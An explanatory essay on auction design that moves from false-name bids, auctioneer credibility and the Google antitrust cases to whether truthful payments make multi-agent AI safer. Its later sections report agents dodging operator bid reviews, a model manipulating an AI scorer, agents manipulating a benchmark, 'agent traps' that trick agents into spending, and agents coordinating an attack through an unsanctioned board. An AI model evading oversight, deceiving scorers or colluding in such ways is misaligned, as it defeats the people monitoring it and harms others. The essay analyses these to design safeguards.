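An identity check helps against false names only if it establishes who owns the company behind each account, since one owner can register several companies. Strict checks add paperwork, reduce privacy and may keep out small developers. They also don't stop separate owners from colluding, whether directly or through a shared agency, because each owner's identity is genuine.

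Charging a fee for each name has a similar drawback. An owner that poses as B and C gains 4 dollars, so a fee of 2 dollars per name would remove the profit. But an honest bidder that values a GPU at 2 dollars could never gain by taking part. A refundable deposit costs honest bidders less, but it deters false names only if the marketplace can detect them and keep the deposit.

The marketplace can also change the auction, for example by always selling the two GPUs as a single lot in a second-price auction, where bidders gain nothing by splitting a bid. But in the first section's example, where A valued the pair at 10 and the other two valued one GPU each at 7 and 6, this would lose 3 dollars of welfare. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a false-name-proof auction that does better than a single lot in simulations, though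 it does not guarantee efficiency.

Alternatively, the auctioneer could require the winners to pay, in total, at least as much as the losers offered. B and C would then owe 10 dollars for GPUs worth 4 to them, so their scheme would fail. But this rule is not truthful. When the winners' true values are 7 and 6, VCG charges them 4 and 3, so the auctioneer has to collect another 3 dollars to reach 10. If it splits this equally, the first bidder pays 5.50. If that bidder reports 5 instead of 7, it still wins and pays only 4.50.

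List prices avoid most of these problems, because a buyer cannot get a lower price on a GPU by using a second name. But if demand exceeds supply and the seller allocates GPUs by lottery, a buyer can improve its chances by entering under several names.

### The auctioneer's invisible bid

Suppose a seller holds a sealed second-price auction and receives bids of 9 and 5 dollars. The winner should pay 5 dollars. But the seller can claim to have received another bid of 8.99 dollars and charge that instead, and the winner, who sees only its own bid and the price, cannot prove otherwise. If bidders expect this, even from an honest seller, they will treat the auction as a first-price auction and bid less than their values, so the rule is no longer truthful in practice.

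Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, consider an auctioneer that communicates with each bidder privately and may break the rules as long as no single bidder can detect it. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer still does best to follow the rules. Their result covers auctions that maximise expected revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose private values come independently from the same distribution. No such auction is sealed, truthful and credible at once. (Each format in the table has the reserve price that maximises revenue.)

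| Auction | Sealed, one round | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner already knows what it owes, so an invented bid cannot raise the price. The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer does not know how high the last bidder would go.

Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars, bidding starts at the best reserve price of 5, and the last real rival leaves at 6. The seller can sell at 6, or pretend that the rival is still there until the price reaches 7. The remaining bidder's value is between 6 and 10, so the seller has a one in four chance of losing the sale before the price reaches 7. Pretending brings in 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 dollars on average, less than the certain 6. In the sealed auction, the seller had already seen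 the bid of 9, so it took no risk.

The choice therefore depends on the market's priorities. Akbarpour and Li, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma?* (2019), observe that some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, which rules out several rounds of bidding. They consider truthfulness most useful when bidders are inexperienced or might spy on one another, and credibility most useful when bidders are anonymous or want to keep their bids private. Automated markets often combine several of these conditions.

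A seller that wants to keep its customers has some reason to avoid cheating that they would notice. A bidder that always pays a cent less than its bid will become suspicious, but one that is overcharged by a few per cent may attribute the difference to competition.

### Sealed digital envelopes

Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2020 that a two-round auction can avoid the trilemma by using cryptographic commitments. A bidder publishes a scrambled version of its bid, which hides the amount but prevents the bidder from later claiming a different one.

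In the first round, each bidder sends a deposit and a commitment to its bid, and the auctioneer sends all the commitments to every bidder. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments. Anyone who refuses is out of the auction and loses the deposit. The auctioneer then applies the second-price rule with a reserve price to the opened bids, and everyone can check the result.

The auctioneer can still enter fake bids, but it has to choose them before it sees the real ones. It could commit to many fake bids of different amounts and later open only those that suit it. Losing the deposit on each unopened bid discourages this, but only if the auctioneer can't keep the forfeited deposits.

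Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars, and the reserve price is 5 dollars. The seller secretly enters a fake bid of 7 dollars.

| Real bidder's value | Chance | Honest seller earns | Fake bid, no deposit | Fake bid, deposit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 20% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 7 | 30% | 5 | 7 | 7 |
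| Average | | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.10 |

When the real value is between 5 and 7, the seller would like to hide its fake bid. It can do so for free if there is no deposit, but with a deposit it has to lose either the deposit or the sale, so the fake bid is no longer profitable on average.

The result depends on how bidders' values are distributed. Ferreira and Weinberg prove full credibility if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that as the price rises, a bidder still willing to pay becomes no less likely to drop out at the next small increase. The even spread in the example meets this condition. For a wider class of distributions, a suitable deposit can make the gain from cheating as small as desired, but not always zero. For distributions in which very high values are even more common, their construction can fail because a fake bid may happen to earn more than the deposits it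 costs.

The auction also needs a secure commitment scheme and a way to collect deposits and enforce their forfeiture. It sells only one item, and the proof doesn't cover collusion among bidders. A second round and a deposit may be acceptable when selling a scarce block of GPUs, but they would be much harder to fit into an advertising exchange that sells each page view in a fraction of a second.

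### What courts found about Google

The American cases against Google show how much an auctioneer can change without its customers being able to check. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in Washington that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results, through its distribution contracts with companies such as Apple. He treated Google's control over ad prices as evidence of monopoly power, not as a separate offence.

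The judge found that Google had adjusted its auction to raise the prices of text ads in small steps, so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. One method, which Google called squashing, reduced the advantage of ads with high expected click rates. Another sometimes randomly swapped ads with similar scores, which gave advertisers a reason to bid more to secure their position.

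Squashing can raise the price the winner pays. In the earlier example, the hotel had a click rate of 5% and bid 4 dollars a click, while the airline had a click rate of 2% and bid 6 dollars. The airline's bid set the hotel's price at 2.40 dollars a click. If the search engine used the square roots of the click rates instead, the hotel would still win but would pay 6 × √(0.02 ÷ 0.05) = 3.79 dollars. The square roots are only an illustration, not Google's formula.

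With a single ad position, the new rule is as truthful as the old one because the hotel still pays its critical price. But the hotel cannot tell from its bill whether the airline bid more or the formula changed. Truthfulness therefore does not protect advertisers from an auctioneer that can quietly choose among truthful rules. The judge's findings concern changes to the formula, and he did not find that Google invented bids.

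Google says that its changes make ads more relevant and useful, and that advertisers never pay more than their maximum bids. The second claim is correct for an ordinary auction, but it would also be true if the seller invented a bid just below the winner's.

In September 2025, Judge Mehta ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its text-ad auctions, so that it could not adjust the auctions to raise prices without advertisers noticing. He declined to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches. Advertisers can therefore learn that a rule has changed and adjust their bids, but they still cannot recalculate the price of a particular click. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

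A second federal case concerns the technology behind display ads on other companies' websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software publishers use to manage their ad space. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, stresses her finding that control of both had let Google restrict alternatives and distort competition. She rejected the claim that Google also monopolised the market for advertisers' buying tools. Google said it would appeal against the rest of the ruling, and that publishers choose its products because they are simple, affordable and effective. In the remedies phase, the government asked the court to make Google sell its exchange, and Google proposed changes to its conduct instead.

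In a separate lawsuit filed in 2020, Texas and other states allege that Google rigged second-price auctions through a secret programme called Bernanke. They say Google sometimes charged the winning advertiser the second-highest bid, paid the publisher only the third-highest, and used the difference to help its own advertising customers win other auctions. With bids of 10, 8 and 5 dollars, the advertiser would pay 8 and the publisher would receive 5, before any fees, and each could believe the second-price auction had been honest. These are claims in a complaint, not findings by a court, and Google says the complaint misrepresents its business.

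## Do truthful payments make multi-agent AI systems safer?

AI agents that work for different owners often want the same thing, such as a processor, a booking or a turn on a shared tool. Some researchers in AI safety see truthful payments as a way to settle these conflicts. Such payments remove some reasons for agents to bluff or mislead each other. They do much less to stop an agent that wants something harmful, or to protect people who are hurt by a sale they take no part in.

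### The case for truthful payments

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) treat auctions as institutions, or sets of rules that help agents with different interests cooperate. They note that impossibility results limit what such rules can achieve in general. But if participants can make payments, Groves mechanisms, the family that includes VCG, can make honesty in each participant's interest and still reach the best outcome.

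Honesty matters most where agents would otherwise have to bargain. Suppose a shared cluster has one GPU-hour left, which agent A values at 10 dollars and agent B at 8. If they negotiate, A might offer B 3 dollars to step aside. B doesn't know A's value, overestimates it, and holds out for 12. A refuses, and the GPU-hour goes unused while they argue. In a second-price auction, neither agent can gain by misstating its value, so A bids 10, B bids 8, and A wins and pays 8.

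Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trace failed bargains like this to private information. They doubt that general progress in AI will solve the problem by default, because the problem comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill. More powerful agents might, however, overcome the computing limits that have often made the revelation principle impractical to apply.

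An auction can replace bargaining most easily when neither agent owns the hour. If B has already booked it, A has to buy it from B, and the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for trade between buyers and sellers applies.

An agent in a truthful auction also has less reason to study its rivals. Dafoe and colleagues note that institutions let agents make simplifying assumptions about how others will behave. A truthful rule makes such assumptions unnecessary. This matters for safety because an agent that profits from predicting its rivals may also profit from misleading them. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent, simply by pursuing profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead others about market conditions. In a second-price auction, an agent gains nothing by misleading rivals in this way if they know what the item is worth to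 them and bid that amount.

Payments also record what a contested resource is worth. If A pays 8 dollars, the cluster's operator learns that another agent valued the hour at 8 dollars, which a quota would not have revealed. The operator should also keep the bids, because a VCG payment can be zero even when several bidders badly want the item.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose economies of agents that work through prices. Every user would receive the same starting amount of a special currency, which their agent could spend on processors, data sets or priority in a queue. Agents could also pay each other to give way. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for some of the currency, then spends it on a request that matters more to its user.

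These are arguments rather than tests of truthful payments among agents, but there is evidence of the problem they address. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. These results date from 2024, so newer models may do better. An auction of fishing permits would make each agent pay for taking a permit that another agent values. But somebody would still have to decide how many permits the lake can sustain. If there are too many, the agents will empty the lake even if they all bid truthfully.

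### What a truthful bid leaves out

A truthful bid shows how much an agent values a resource, but not whether the agent should get it. If an agent that sends scam emails values a GPU-hour at 50 dollars and a clinic values it at 30, the scam agent wins when both bid truthfully. In a first-price auction, it might have bid too low and lost.

The bid may also differ from what the agent's user wants, for instance because a wrong prompt has changed the agent's preferences. Hammond and colleagues stress that even agents that each serve their owners faithfully can produce disastrous results together. Truthful payments can help such agents divide scarce resources, but they cannot correct an owner's bad aims.

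An operator could search the bids for warning signs. If an agent whose job is to book meetings offers 500 dollars for access to a payroll system, the operator should investigate. But an agent that knows about the search has a reason to lie. Suppose the operator reviews every bid above 100 dollars and the highest rival bid is 40. If the agent bids 99 instead of 500, it still wins and pays 40, but avoids the review. The proof of truthfulness assumes that a bid affects only who wins and what they pay, which is no longer true when the operator also uses bids for surveillance.

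### When the harm falls on outsiders

VCG counts only the losses of those who submit reports. Suppose that A's job overloads a public website and costs the site's users 5 dollars. A still wins the GPU-hour and pays 8 dollars. Counting the users' loss, A's use of the hour is worth 10 − 5 = 5 dollars, less than the 8 dollars B's use would have been worth.

If the auctioneer can measure the harm, it can add those 5 dollars to A's price if A wins. A's bid of 10 then counts as 5, so B wins and pays 5. This rule is still truthful. To win, A would have to bid more than 13, and it would then pay 13 for an hour that it values at 10.

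To pick the right winner here, the auctioneer only needs to know whether the harm is more than 2 dollars, the difference between the bids. An error in the estimate would still change the price. If the auctioneer estimated the harm at 3 dollars instead of 5, B would pay 7 dollars.

Getting a reliable estimate of the harm is harder. The auctioneer cannot rely on A's word, because A does best by reporting no harm. The auctioneer could let the outsiders join the VCG auction as bidders who want A to lose. But if a single outsider would suffer the whole 5 dollars of harm and reports it, the formula charges that outsider 2 dollars to avoid the harm, because its report moves the hour from A, who values it at 10 dollars, to a bidder who values it at 8.

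If five outsiders lose 1 dollar each, none of them pays, because B would still have won if any one of their reports were removed. That is fairer, but it also lets a group of outsiders exaggerate together without paying, much like the colluding losers in the previous section.

The law can instead make A pay for the harm afterwards. If A expects to owe 5 dollars in damages, the hour is worth only 5 dollars to it, so its truthful bid is 5 dollars. Nobody has to estimate the harm in advance, but someone has to trace it to A often enough, and A has to be able to pay.

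| How the harm of 5 counts | A's bid, after any adjustment | Winner | Auction price | Total value, with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | A | 8 | 5 |
| Auctioneer adds it to A's cost | 5 | B | 5 | 8 |
| A always pays full damages | 5 | B | 5 | 8 |
| A pays damages three times in ten | 8.50 | A | 8 | 5 |
| A has only 1 dollar to lose | 9 | A | 8 | 5 |

A deposit of 5 dollars would solve the problem in the last row. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, requires whoever deploys an agent to post a similar bond. If the agent causes harm, the system either destroys the bond or pays it to those harmed. Paying the victims compensates them but gives people a reason to invent claims, while destroying the bond removes that reason but gives the victims no money from it.

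Theorists are also working on payments for cases where nobody reports their preferences. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) considers a system that cannot control an agent directly and has to infer the agent's preferences. The system can learn payments that make the agent account for its effects on others, and the paper proves that this can maximize total welfare. The system's operator would still have to include outsiders' losses in that total.

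Some side effects are easier to price than others. Tomašev and colleagues mention the carbon footprint of running agents, which an operator can estimate from a job's electricity use. The damage from a thousand misleading articles is much harder to price. Dafoe and colleagues warn more generally that cooperation can hurt those it leaves out. Reputation systems on the dark web, for example, help criminals trust each other. A better market for agents could therefore increase harm to outsiders if it makes harmful deals easier to arrange.

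### Equal budgets and unequal agents

An auction measures value by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. A user with 10 dollars and an urgent medical question cannot outbid a user with 10,000 dollars who offers 12 to have holiday photos sorted an hour sooner. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want users to start with equal budgets. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" is passed if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

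VCG can fail this test even with equal budgets. In an example from the first section, two bidders each won one GPU, but one paid 4 and the other paid 3. If both had started with 10 credits, the first would have 6 left and would envy the second, who would have 7. A common price would remove the envy, but Vickrey showed that it is not truthful for bidders that want several GPUs. A designer may therefore have to choose between truthfulness and fairness in Dworkin's sense.

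A special currency also brings back the need to predict what rivals will do. If a credit can buy only computing, it is worth whatever it will buy later. An agent deciding whether to spend 6 credits on Monday has to guess Friday's prices, which depend on the other agents' plans. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which auctions with such currencies worked well, provided the agents could foresee the consequences of giving way.

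They also acknowledge that equal budgets would not give everyone equal chances. People without an agent, or who do not want one, would have no say. More capable agents might bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. A truthful rule helps with the bidding, because agents gain little from bidding cleverly. In negotiation, by contrast, preliminary studies found that more capable assistants got better deals for their users.

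A more productive agent can still pull ahead under a truthful rule. Suppose one agent can earn 12 dollars from each GPU-hour and another can earn 8. The first agent outbids the second for every hour, pays 8 dollars and gains 4. After 100 hours it is 400 dollars ahead, and its owner can buy a better model that earns 15 dollars an hour. Tomašev and colleagues call this a dangerous feedback loop. Hammond and colleagues see a similar risk in models that perform better when they use more computing to answer, because money then buys ability directly.

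An agent may also buy capacity to keep it from a rival. Suppose a GPU-hour earns an agent 6 dollars from its own use, plus another 5 because the rival can't serve its customers without that hour. The agent truthfully bids 11 dollars and beats the rival's bid of 9. VCG counts the extra 5 dollars as a benefit, although they come at the expense of the rival or its customers.

An operator can make it harder to accumulate power in this way. Tomašev and colleagues discuss rules from local community currencies, such as keeping the money in circulation and limiting its exchange for ordinary money. *Resourced Authority* is stricter. It allows only people to hold endowments, and an agent can affect its own funding only through results that someone has independently attested.

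### Agents with nothing to lose

Payments influence an agent only if its objective takes them into account, and Dafoe and colleagues limit their claim about Groves mechanisms to such agents. An agent instructed only to finish a job has no reason to save its owner's money, so it might bid a million dollars for a GPU-hour. If two such agents compete, the higher bidder wins and its owner pays a ruinous price.

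Fines have the same weakness. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes to make compliance with a system's rules each agent's dominant strategy. It writes the agent's utility from an action a as

uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a),

where uᵢ(a) is what the agent would get without the rules and Sᵢ(a) is the sanction. If an agent can gain at most 5 dollars by breaking a rule, an expected fine of more than 5 is enough. The paper wants this to work whatever goes on inside the model. But the formula assumes that the agent minds the fine, and that depends on what goes on inside the model. The paper also proposes restricting which actions agents can take, which works even on an agent that is indifferent to fines.

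Developers could train agents to care about money, but those agents would then have a reason to get it by other means. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may deceive people to collect rewards for work they have not done. It seems safer to leave the financial stake with the owner, who can change the agent's instructions or switch it off after a loss. But the owner has to notice the loss in time, which is difficult if the agent makes thousands of trades an hour.

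Some agents may bypass the market. A price of 8 dollars does not restrain an agent that can take the GPU-hour without paying. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. Access controls are the appropriate way to stop this kind of behaviour.

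### What has to accompany the payments

Most of the support for the safeguards below comes from comparisons with human markets rather than from tests with agents. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports that the first live marketplaces for agents combine tests of the agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals.

An operator has to know who is behind each agent, especially when starting budgets are equal, because someone with ten false names would get ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each budget belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or people vouching for each other. This would not stop someone from selling their account. For an agent's track record, they suggest signed digital credentials, which are only as trustworthy as whoever issues them. Hammond and colleagues also support agent IDs to help with monitoring and trust.

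There is little direct support for spending limits. Tomašev and colleagues remark only that "Higher bids may require additional approvals". But they also describe "agent traps", web pages or other inputs that trick an agent into spending money, and these are a good reason to have limits. Suppose a trap makes an agent bid 500 dollars for a GPU-hour worth 5. If the next bid is 8, the agent pays 8 under the second-price rule and loses 3 dollars. But if the attacker is also the seller, an accomplice can bid 499, and the agent loses 494 dollars. A spending limit of 20 dollars would keep the loss to 15 dollars at most.

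In a single second-price auction, a fixed limit does not affect truthfulness, since the agent bids its value or the limit, whichever is lower. This does not hold in a VCG auction for bundles, as the previous section showed. Requiring approval for bids above 20 dollars can also make bids less truthful, because an agent may bid 19.99 to avoid the delay.

Damages can make bids reflect harm to outsiders, but only if the law makes someone pay them. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and courts have said little about what users and developers should expect of an agent. It is also unclear how to divide blame when several agents cause harm together. Hammond and colleagues suggest joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of those responsible.

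Tomašev and colleagues prefer to treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. But a newly formed group of agents may lack the assets and directors that a company usually has, so their proposal would probably also need deposits or compulsory insurance.

Agents trade too fast for people to check every deal, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of monitoring. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity, a second automated system could put accounts on hold while it gathers evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. All three tiers would rely on records that nobody can alter.

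The obvious weakness of automated oversight is that agents may manipulate the overseers. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when the scorer was presented as another language model, and never when it was presented as human. The model is old and had learned the trick in training, but nobody had told it to manipulate the scorer.

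Hammond and colleagues point to the automatic circuit breakers that pause trading in financial markets when prices move too sharply. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Tomašev and colleagues also want a way to freeze a single agent or quarantine a single transaction. Acting quickly matters because one doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, as research cited by Hammond and colleagues showed.

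A circuit breaker that responds only to prices would miss many safety problems. For example, when A's job harmed a website's users, the price was an ordinary 8 dollars. Halting the auction also achieves little if agents can keep using the processors without it.

### Are markets a good way to govern agents?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect a vast economy of agents to emerge whether or not anyone plans it, so they argue that people should design its markets deliberately. They think no central coordinator could process everyone's preferences, while prices can adjust quickly as needs change. They cite a theoretical traffic study in which planners who directly controlled most of the vehicles could not do as well as decentralised competition.

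Several works from 2026 also favour designing the rules as well as the agents. *Institutional AI* calls mechanism design the appropriate theoretical foundation for aligning groups of agents. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* argues that the market itself must be aligned, and warns that otherwise an owner might gain an advantage just by running many agents in parallel. In simulations for *The Market Is the Reward*, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules. These results are evidence that rules matter, but they don't show that markets make agents safe.

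Hammond and colleagues put more weight on the dangers. They worry that agents will collude, as pricing software may have done at German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors. They also worry that failures will spread from one agent to the next, and they suggest that in some conflicts it may be better not to deploy agents at all. They still recommend mechanism design as a source of ideas for dealing with private information. Tomašev and colleagues think the loss of human jobs may be the most significant challenge of an agent economy that is open to the human economy.

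More intelligent agents could make some markets work worse, as *The Market Is the Reward* points out. Suppose half the agents that sell research reports do good work, worth 10 dollars to a buyer, and the other half do bad work, worth 2. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 6, the average value. If good work costs 7 dollars to produce, the good agents leave. Buyers who reason correctly will see this and offer only 2, while naive buyers might have kept the market going. Truthful bidding does not solve this while nobody can verify quality.

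*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that incentives lose their effect over time as participants adapt to them, so an institution has to change or it stops working. The paper suggests that agent marketplaces could learn better rules over time. But if future rules depend on current bids, agents have the same reason to misreport as the returning users in the section on computing capacity. An operator that wants to keep the benefits of truthfulness should therefore change the rules rarely, and preferably base the changes on something other than bids.

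The favourable view is most convincing for a closed market, such as a company's own cluster, where the operator knows every participant, controls access to the machines and can measure most side effects. It is least convincing for an open market among strangers, where all of this is difficult. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials, for example on a university's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. These trials should also run the same agents under simple quotas or fixed prices, and count the losses of people who did not bid.
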